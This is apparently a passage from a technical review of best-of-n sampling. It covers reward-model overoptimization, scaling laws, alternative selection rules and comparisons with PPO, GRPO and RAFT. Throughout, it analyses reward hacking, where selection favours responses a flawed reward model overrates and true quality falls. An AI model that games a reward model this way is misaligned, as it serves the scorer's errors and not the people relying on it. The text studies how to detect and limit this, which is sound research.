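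A 6-billion-parameter base policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. Results from only two policy sizes are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores for single prompts vary much less smoothly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked the right answer, a sponge. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the top-scored response described a tornado. Its proxy reward was higher than the sponge's (0.90 versus 0.23), but its gold reward was lower (−0.34 versus 0.48). At 30,000 samples, the top-scored response described a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

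The gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which labeled the proxy's training data, but not how far those labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If selection favors responses that the gold model rates higher than people would, true quality could peak at fewer samples than the experiment found.

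### How much selection can the preference data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a September paper, propose one. They find that the highest achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence, in nats. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain.

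The limit from K is the same √KL ceiling that applies to any policy when rewards are normal. The limit from M comes from a counting argument. In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response. The most that even a perfect use of the data could achieve is to pick the best of those 2pM, so the gain is at most

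σ√(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even if the labels are noisy.

The researchers tested the law with modern open models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by training on more of the prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded, for each proxy, the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

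For each setting, they fitted four curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the results of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table gives R² for three of the settings. In the rows with noisy labels, random errors changed about a third of the gold model's preference labels.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
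| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, the proposed curve had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest one. Choosing responses by exponential tilting instead of best-of-n gave nearly the same results.

The experiment clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M, but it distinguishes much less decisively between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fit better in statistical tests. The curves are hard to tell apart because ln M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6. Once each curve is fitted with its own a and b, the two differ by only a few percent of the total rise.

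If the law is right, n should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1 nats, and the data supports a divergence of about ln(pM). If pM is 100, the data limits the gain to 3.26σ, and the √KL ceiling reaches that value at about 550 samples. With ten times as many comparisons, the two limits meet at about 5,400 samples, but the highest possible gain rises only to 3.90σ. So extra data mainly lets a developer use a larger n, and extra samples without extra data soon stop helping.

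This rule describes growth but can't give a value of n for a particular system, because nobody knows p. The fits also test only the height of the peak, not the number of samples at which it occurs. The theorem predicts that the gain will level off, not fall. The gain falls when a proxy gives misleading scores to responses its training data doesn't cover, and the theorem excludes this case by assuming the best possible use of the data.

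Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the law holds even when some of its assumptions are not fully met. For the four test prompts they examined closely, the gold rewards were not quite normal but skewed toward low values. The law also fit closely from 600 comparisons upward, which makes a threshold like the one at 2,000 in Gao and colleagues' experiment unlikely, perhaps because the new proxies started from much stronger language models. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

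### Competition between right and wrong answers

When answers are either right or wrong, we can study overoptimization without a gold model. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, from October 2026, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada treat best-of-n as a competition between correct and incorrect responses. If the base policy is right with probability p, a batch of n responses contains about np correct ones and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. The selected response is correct if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

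With two samples, selection matters only if one response is correct and the other isn't. If the reward model prefers the correct one with probability q, going from one sample to two changes the accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1),

so accuracy rises if q is above one half. At very large n, the average scores no longer matter, and the group with the heavier upper tail wins. These two conditions are separate, so there are four possible patterns. The table describes them for normally distributed scores, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and incorrect responses.

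| Accuracy as n grows | Condition on the means | Condition on the spreads | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | μc > μw | σc > σw | 18% |
| Rises, then falls | μc > μw | σc < σw | 71% |
| Falls, then rises | μc < μw | σc > σw | 1% |
| Keeps falling | μc < μw | σc < σw | 10% |

The last column comes from measurements with real reward models, described below. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues found the same four shapes.

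Incorrect responses win at large n when their scores vary more, because the highest of n normal scores lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. A larger standard deviation therefore adds more and more to the top score as n grows, while a lead in the mean stays constant. Setting the two top scores equal gives the point at which the incorrect responses catch up:

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

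n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If correct responses lead by 1 point on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, n* is e^5.56, or about 260. If they lead by 0.5 points, n* is e^1.39, or about 4. Halving the lead divides the exponent by four, so a small loss of accuracy in the reward model can make a previously safe number of samples harmful.

Yano and colleagues found that n* matched the best number of samples well in simulations with normal scores, but the formula is approximate. It ignores p and uses √(2 ln n), which overstates the maximum. Suppose that half of the base policy's responses are correct and that the standard deviations are 1.0 for correct and 1.3 for incorrect responses. With a lead of 0.5 points, accuracy peaks at 57% with about four samples, as the formula predicts. With a lead of 1 point, accuracy peaks at about 71% with between 10 and 20 samples, but n*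 is 260. Accuracy has fallen to 64% by that point, and it reaches 42% at 10,000 samples. A developer who used n* as the best n would then draw more than ten times too many samples.

An imperfect reward model also slows improvement when the correct responses have the heavier tail. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. With an imperfect reward model whose scores are normally distributed, and r = σc/σw above 1, the chance of failure shrinks roughly as n^(1 − r²), apart from factors that change more slowly. If r is 1.2, halving the chance of failure takes nearly five times as many samples.

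### What real reward models do

Yano and colleagues tested these ideas on an existing collection of 10,000 responses to each of many math and programming problems, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. They scored the responses with six open reward models. Correct responses had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of all cases, incorrect responses scored lower on average but their scores varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

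Overall accuracy still kept rising up to 8,192 samples for the four reward models below. The table also shows the problems where the researchers found reward hacking, meaning that accuracy eventually declined.

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 → 8,192 | Problems with reward hacking, n = 32 → 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% → 37.3% | 15.8% → 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 4 billion parameters | 33.1% → 37.5% | 25.2% → 17.9% |
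| Skywork-V2, 8 billion parameters | 33.5% → 39.5% | 15.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% → 34.3% | 19.0% → 5.7% |

So an average over many problems can hide a severe decline on some of them. The drops in the last column are probably larger than on a typical problem, because these problems seem to have been chosen for their declining accuracy. The results at 8,192 samples also depend on a few top-scoring responses, since every batch comes from the same pool of 10,000.

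Overall accuracy keeps rising even though the condition for an eventual fall holds in 71% of cases. One reason is that the fall may come only at a much larger n. When the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored math answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, correct responses had a mean score of 8.3 and a variance of 7.1, while incorrect ones had a mean of 4.7 and a variance of 12. By the formula, the highest score among incorrect responses matches the highest among correct ones at about 25,000 samples.

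Another reason is that variance is a poor measure of the upper tail when scores are skewed. In the same data, the scores of incorrect responses are skewed downward, so much of their variance comes from answers with very low scores. Best-of-n never selects these answers, however many samples the developer draws, so the condition on the spreads probably overstates how often accuracy will fall. A better test would compare only the top scores of correct and incorrect responses, but it requires enough answers of known correctness to see both upper tails.

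## Which selection rule and which n work best with an imperfect reward model?

If too many of the highest-scored responses are bad, a developer can draw fewer samples or use a rule that doesn't always pick the highest-scored response. Researchers disagree about whether changing the rule is worth the effort, in large part because they measure errors and success differently.

### Why plain best-of-n can fall short

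Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that every response has a true reward between 0 and some maximum, taken here as 1. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error ε² over the base policy's responses. They judge a selection rule by its regret, which is how far its expected true reward falls below that of a good comparison policy π*.

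The achievable regret depends on coverage, which is how likely the base policy is to produce the responses that π* gives. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π*, so a lower C means better coverage. If the base policy is right 1% of the time and π* gives only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the base policy, then C is 100.

Every policy has such a coefficient, C, which limits the harm from scoring errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on a policy's responses is at most √C · ε. For best-of-n with continuous scores, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the average error can reach about 7ε for best-of-100 and 71ε for best-of-10,000.

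Errors come near this limit when they are concentrated in a few responses. An ε of 0.01 could mean that 1% of responses score 0.1 too high, or that one in 10,000 scores a full point too high. A batch of 100 will probably contain a response overrated by 0.1, and a batch of 10,000 one overrated by a full point.

Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most

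C · ln(1/ε)/n + √n · ε.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*, but the second term grows and eventually becomes the larger of the two. With the best choice of n, the regret is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), and for every n there is a problem on which the regret is at least that large. The lower limit on regret for any method is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, nearly five times ε, and the ratio grows as the reward model improves.

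Their alternative, the χ² rule (after the divergence it penalizes), maximizes the expected score minus β times (C − 1)/2, where C is the new policy's own coverage coefficient. It thus penalizes the quantity that lets errors do harm. The solution multiplies each response's base probability by

max(0, (score − c)/β),

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities sum to one. Above the cutoff, the weight rises in a straight line, whereas exponential tilting makes it rise exponentially. With the right β, the regret is proportional to √C · ε, which matches the limit for any method. Extra samples don't weaken this guarantee, because β alone sets how strongly the rule selects. The price is a somewhat larger batch, of the order of 1/ε samples instead of ε^(−2/3), or 100 instead of 22 at ε = 0.01. The ideal β also depends on ε and C, which a developer rarely knows.

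Huang and colleagues identify an exception when π* makes no response more than K times as likely as the base policy does. Best-of-n with n near K · ln(1/ε) then comes within a logarithmic factor of √K · ε. In the earlier example, where answers are either right or wrong, every likelihood ratio is 100, so K equals C and a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. But when quality is graded and rewards are normally distributed, a tilted policy that gains one standard deviation has a C of only 2.7, while its largest likelihood ratio has no limit.

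### The reply from win rates

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion by using different measures. They measure reward-model quality by the pairwise error δ, the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two base-policy responses is better. They measure success by the win rate against the base policy.

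Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as under the original model, so scoring errors can lower the win rate by at most about n · δ. There is a further loss if π* relies on responses that it makes far more than n times as likely, because n samples will usually miss them. Sriraman and Block prove that no rule based on samples and scores can improve on this trade-off in general by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n is therefore essentially optimal for win rate if n is chosen well, but too large an n still lowers it.

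To remove the decline at large n, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n responses and returning one at random from the top n/M. With M = 10, drawing 10 responses gives ordinary best-of-10, which wins 90.9% of comparisons according to the reward model. Drawing 100 means choosing at random among the top ten, which wins 94.6%, and the win rate never exceeds 95%, however large n is. Performance stops falling because extra samples barely change the selection. Developers still have to tune M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern.

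The guarantee is weak for real reward models at large n. If δ is 5%, n · δ reaches 1 at 20 samples, which is already the most a win rate can fall. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 disagreed with labelers on 37% of pairs, though noise in the labels explains part of that. The paper is also purely theoretical.

### Which assumptions fit which use?

The two results don't contradict each other, because a reward model can have a low pairwise error and a high squared error, or the reverse. If its scores are double the true rewards, it has no pairwise error but a large squared error, and best-of-n selects the same responses as it would with the true rewards. When many responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores reverse many comparisons but hardly affect the squared error.

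The measures of success also differ. Suppose two policies each beat the base policy 90% of the time. The first loses the remaining comparisons narrowly, while the second loses them by giving dangerous medical advice. The policies have equal win rates but different expected true rewards. Huang and colleagues show best-of-n doing badly in cases that involve rare responses with large errors, which matter much less for win rate. Sriraman and Block show that the χ² rule can have an arbitrarily worse win rate than their own rule.

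For right-or-wrong answers, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers, which share an author (Block), find a well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal. The win-rate analysis fits a general chat assistant better, because people compare answers and reward models are trained on comparisons. Expected reward is the better measure when the size of a mistake matters, as with harmful advice or partly correct proofs. But the expected-reward analysis needs scores on the same scale as the true reward, which training on comparisons doesn't provide.

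Both analyses guard against the worst errors a reward model could make for a given average error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a cautious version of best-of-n, points out that real reward models may make less damaging errors.

### Softer rules on one set of scores

Suppose a batch of six responses scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). A λ near zero gives plain best-of-n, and a very large λ makes all n responses about equally likely. For example, if λ = 0.2 and the top response scores 0.9, its weight is e^4.5, or about 90. If the weights of all n responses add up to 183, the top response has a 49% chance of being picked.

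For the χ² rule with β = 0.2, the six weights must average 1, which puts the cutoff at 0.4. The weights are then 2.5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The full algorithm goes through a second batch, accepting each response with probability equal to its weight divided by 3 (the weight for a perfect score of 1), and returns the first one it accepts.

Sriraman and Block's rule with M = 3 chooses evenly between the top two.

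Best-of-Tails, the method by Hsu and colleagues, adjusts its caution to each prompt. It starts by measuring how closely the top scores crowd toward the maximum of 1:

1. Take the top K scores, with K about √n. Here K is 2.
2. Divide the next score's distance from 1 by each top score's distance from 1. The third score is 0.4 away and the top two are 0.1 and 0.2 away, which gives ratios of 4 and 2.
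3. Average the logarithms of the ratios to get κ, which is 1.04 here.
4. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts. For a typical prompt, α is 1.5.
5. Give each response the weight [1 + (α − 1) · score/λ]^(1/(α − 1)) and choose at random in proportion.

As α approaches 1, the weights become those of soft best-of-n. At α = 2, they rise linearly, as in the χ² rule.

| Score | Plain best-of-6 | Soft, λ = 0.2 | χ² rule, β = 0.2 | Random from top third | Best-of-Tails, α = 1.5, λ = 0.2 |
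|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 49% | 42% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 30% | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 11% | 17% | 0% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 7% | 8% | 0% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| True reward if all scores are right | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| True reward if the top response is really worth 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

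In this example, choosing from the top third instead of taking the top-scored response loses 0.05 when the scores are right and gains 0.30 when the top response is badly overrated. This softer selection is better on average if such an error occurs more than one time in seven.

The settings aren't comparable across columns. Best-of-Tails looks especially cautious here because its formula has no cutoff. Even at α = 2, where it is meant to match the χ² rule, it would choose the top response only 25% of the time. Soft best-of-n, the χ² rule and Best-of-Tails depend on the scale of the scores, so they need new settings for each new reward model. Choosing from a top fraction uses only the order of the scores, as plain best-of-n does.

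### What softening can and can't fix

As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the exponentially tilted policy with strength λ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the soft best-of-n policy is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ))/n,

and that the 1/n rate can't be improved in general. With λ = 0.2, the bound is 0.37 nats for 100 samples and 0.04 for 1,000. Halving λ to 0.1 raises it 150-fold, so strong selection still takes many samples.

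Convergence to the tilted policy is useful only if tilting toward this reward model is a good idea. Aminian and colleagues bound the regret when the reward model is wrong. For plain best-of-n, their bound depends on the largest error on any response. Softening replaces this with an average that gives large errors extra weight, but adds a term λ · ln B, where 1/B is the base policy's probability of giving one of the truly best responses. If that probability is 1%, λ = 0.1 adds 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Softening can lower the bound when a few errors are much larger than the rest, but both bounds are worst-case limits, so a smaller one doesn't guarantee a better result.

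The experimental results are consistent with this. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter language model and prompts from a safety dataset, and a language model judged the responses. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the fall.

Results for robot control are similar but less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates, with λ between 0.06 and 2. No single setting gave both the most tasks completed safely and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the benefit modest.

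### Measured gains over plain best-of-n

Huang and colleagues compared the χ² rule with best-of-8,192 using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell in the table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single response, first for best-of-8,192 and then for the χ² rule.

| Reward model | Grade-school math | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
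| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The χ² rule was ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point for grade-school math and 4 to 6 points for the other tests. Its gain was clearest with the weakest reward model on grade-school math, where best-of-8,192 did worse than no selection.

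The comparison also favors the χ² rule, because the researchers picked its best β but held n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A developer who noticed the decline would use fewer samples. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with an optimal n mostly outperformed the χ² rule in practice, giving better results or needing fewer samples. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong scoring hid their rule's advantage, because theory predicts little difference in that case.

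Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on the same three kinds of problems with up to 1,024 samples, using three language models and four reward models. Plain and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined, while the χ² rule leveled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the χ² rule without declining. It needs a fairly large batch because its estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples. It can also go wrong when the reward distribution has several peaks. The evidence for softer rules is therefore strongest where n is large, the reward model is weak and nobody has tuned n.

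### Combining several reward models

A developer can also make the score more accurate by averaging several reward models. In the earlier example with true rewards of standard deviation 1 and independent noise of standard deviation 2, averaging four models with independent errors would halve the noise. Best-of-100 would then gain 1.77 points of true reward instead of 1.12. Taking the lowest of the four scores is more cautious because it penalizes responses that the models disagree about.

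Reward models share many of their errors, especially if they learn from the same comparisons. If every model in an ensemble overrates long answers, so does their average. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a 2023 finding that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but don't eliminate it. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring, since every model has to score every response.

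### Choosing n in practice

The most direct way to choose n is to try several values on held-out prompts and have people or a stronger model judge the selected responses. If each batch contains the previous one, doubling n changes the selected response only half the time, and otherwise the earlier rating can be reused. Testing n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 therefore takes an average of five ratings per prompt instead of nine.

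The results will still be noisy. If two values of n lead to different verdicts on 20% of prompts, the difference in success rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2 percentage points. But n doesn't have to be exact. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' law, the gain peaked at about 1,400 samples, and 140 samples would give 96% of the peak gain. When the measured curve is nearly flat, the smaller n is the sensible choice because it takes less compute and leaves less room for errors that both the reward model and the judge miss.

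A held-out set gives one n for all prompts, although some prompts decline much earlier than others. For right-or-wrong problems, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a stopping rule that works on each prompt separately and needs no correct answers:

1. Draw and score at least 32 responses.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct responses.
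3. If the lower one has the larger standard deviation, use the earlier formula to estimate n*, the point at which incorrect responses catch up.
4. Stop once the number of samples reaches n*, and return the highest-scored response so far. Otherwise draw more, up to the planned limit.

If the means differ by 1 point and the standard deviations by 0.35, n* is 59. But n* is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.30 would give 260, and one of 0.40 would give 23, in which case the rule stops at the minimum of 32. Standard deviations are hard to estimate that precisely from a few dozen scores. As the previous section explained, n* can also lie well beyond the point where accuracy peaks.

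Even so, Yano and colleagues found a benefit from early stopping when they tested it with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which accuracy declined particularly often as n grew. On the problems with a decline, early stopping gave higher accuracy than the full batch and used far fewer samples. On problems where accuracy kept rising, it brought no improvement, as expected.

The rule's assumption fails in the 11% of cases where incorrect responses scored higher on average. In most of these cases, the incorrect responses also had the larger spread, so the rule wouldn't trigger. Stopping would reduce accuracy only in the remaining 1% or so, where accuracy would have recovered at large n.

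## How does best-of-n compare with reinforcement learning?

Developers who have prompts and a way to score responses can also use reinforcement learning to improve a policy. Reinforcement learning differs from rejection-sampling fine-tuning in how often the policy changes between samples and in what it does with low-scoring responses.

### Breadth and depth

Meta's team used both methods, and *Llama 2* compares their breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has breadth because the team drew many responses to each prompt, but all of them came from one fixed policy, and the team fine-tuned only after collecting the whole dataset. Reinforcement learning with PPO draws only one response per prompt, but it has depth because it updates the policy and draws the next responses from the updated version.

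Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. PPO makes a response's tokens more likely if the reward is higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is lower. A rule called clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction per batch (20% for Llama 2).

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a reinforcement learning method that has no critic. Like best-of-n, it draws several responses to each prompt, but it uses them to update the model over many training steps. Each update weights a response by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

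For Llama 2, PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a full run took 18 to 37 hours. PPO changed the policy that generated the responses hundreds of times in one run, whereas rejection sampling changed it once per version.

The team points out that repeated rounds narrow this difference, because each round samples from an updated policy. Shorter rounds make the methods more alike. If each round is a single small update, rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses samples from a policy as recent as PPO's, and the two methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each response.

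### One prompt under both updates

Both kinds of update move the model's weights in the direction

Σ wᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ|x),

where ∇log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction that raises the log probability of response yᵢ fastest, and wᵢ is that response's weight. Fine-tuning on the winner gives the winner a weight of 1 and all other responses a weight of 0. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO also use negative weights.

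A toy policy can write only the four responses from earlier, which score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It gives each a probability of 25% and has one adjustable number per response. A batch of four happens to contain each response once, so the mean score is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.19. The table shows one update of each kind, with step sizes chosen so that the top response reaches 40% in both cases.

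| Score | Weight, fine-tuning on the winner | Weight, GRPO | Probability after fine-tuning | Probability after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.43 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.39 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.65 | 20% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0 | −1.17 | 20% | 15% |

Fine-tuning on the winner also lowers the other three probabilities, since all four must sum to one, but it lowers them all by the same amount. GRPO raises the probability of the second-best response and lowers that of the worst response the most, so the expected score rises to 0.50, compared with 0.48 for fine-tuning.

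PPO would use only one of the four responses. If it drew the response scoring 0.3 and the critic had predicted 0.425, PPO would make that response less likely. Unlike best-of-n, PPO depends on the size of the scores. The Llama 2 team found it important to rescale the scores before PPO, to improve stability and to balance them against the KL penalty.

When responses are simply right or wrong, training only to raise the probability of right responses would push the policy in the same direction as training only to lower the probability of wrong ones, given unlimited fresh samples. This is because the two probabilities sum to one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) similarly argues that, under common assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered responses, with positive weights for right ones and negative weights for wrong ones.

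The choice matters a great deal in real training, which uses only a few samples per prompt and often several updates per batch. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems with eight responses per problem. One version learned only from correct responses and another only from incorrect ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

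Training only on correct responses raised pass@1, but pass@k fell below the original model's for k above 8. Training only on incorrect responses matched or beat the original model at every k up to 256, and often did as well as PPO and GRPO. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on correct responses brought no improvement, while training on incorrect ones reached 94.0% on the MATH test set, about the same as GRPO's 93.9%.

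Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at how each update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Rewarding a right response makes the tokens in it more likely and every alternative less likely, including tokens that would have led to another right answer. Penalizing a wrong response makes its tokens less likely and shifts probability to the alternatives, mostly to those the model already favored. Penalizing wrong responses therefore leaves the model with more ways to solve a problem than rewarding right ones does.

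### Reward, divergence and overoptimization

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n in the experiment described earlier, which used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence for the same gain. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy, and its divergence grows only logarithmically with n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the last one, so its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

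The gold reward also followed a different curve under PPO:

R = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β·d. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 with a divergence of 20 nats and is still 1.66 at 40 nats. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The two methods look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward instead of the divergence. At first, PPO needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later overtook best-of-n and reached a higher peak gold reward. So PPO's large divergence didn't mean that it had exploited the reward model more.

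The main comparison used no KL penalty. Adding one gave PPO a higher proxy reward at the same divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early. The researchers mostly used default PPO settings and warn that this result could depend on those settings.

Later theory suggests that the extra divergence isn't inherent in reinforcement learning. When rewards are normally distributed, exponential tilting, the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, needs slightly less divergence than best-of-n for the same average reward. Much of PPO's divergence must therefore come from changes that barely raise the reward. The form of the reward matters too. Variational best-of-n, which also trains with PPO, achieved much better trade-offs between win rate and divergence than PPO on the raw reward.

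### RAFT, PPO and GRPO on math problems

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually needs no reward model, because a program can check the final answer. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT, the repeated rejection-sampling method, in this setting. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 math problems. Each iteration used 1,024 problems, with four responses per problem for RAFT and GRPO. They tuned every algorithm separately and measured accuracy on three math benchmarks, averaged over 16 responses per problem.

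| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Plain RAFT came within a point of PPO on both models. RAFT++ still learns only from the best responses, but like PPO, it weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote the response, and it clips large changes. With both additions, it came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the first model and 0.8 on the second. Weighting without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

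RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed markedly after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++'s responses had become much less varied, which left less to select from. Raising the limit on probability increases from 20% to 28% kept responses more varied and improved the later stages of training.

Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient method, gives every right response a weight of +1 and every wrong one −1. If the model samples four responses to a problem and all are wrong, Reinforce makes all four less likely but doesn't show the model what to write instead. This happens often on hard problems. A model that is right 5% of the time gets all four wrong 81% of the time. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, because every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is therefore zero.

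Xiong and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing one part of Reinforce at a time, using the Llama model. Dropping problems with only wrong answers brought the largest improvement. Dropping problems with only right answers made little difference, as did dividing rewards by their standard deviation. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding problems whose answers are all wrong. Their variant, Reinforce-Rej, drops problems whose answers are all wrong or all right and otherwise leaves Reinforce unchanged. It matched GRPO while diverging less from the starting model.

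Dropping problems with all-wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, however. One tested variant only subtracted the group's mean from each reward, which also gives these problems zero weight, but it didn't improve the reward.

### Larger gaps in later comparisons

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) found a much bigger advantage for reinforcement learning. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base to filter and transform a range of integers and compute a single number from the result. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the best of nine settings on each of three problem sets, while GRPO used one untuned recipe. On two sets of 100 problems, where each method could use 19,200 responses, GRPO scored 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points higher on new problems. On a third set of 73 problems that the starting model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8%, while one round of fine-tuning reached 66.9%,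 about the same as the starting model's 67.3%.

Stale samples explain part of the gap. Fine-tuning used a single batch of responses from the starting model, while GRPO drew new ones at each of 300 steps. Three rounds of resampling and fine-tuning raised accuracy to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap. However, this gain isn't much larger than the differences of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when testing the same model on another machine. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT resampled in every iteration and had thousands of times as many problems to learn from.

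The selection rule probably also hurt fine-tuning. It kept every correct response, so easy problems dominated the training data. In the mixed-difficulty set, only 595 of 7,961 examples came from hard problems. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, and fine-tuning might have done better on them with a limit on the number of examples per problem.

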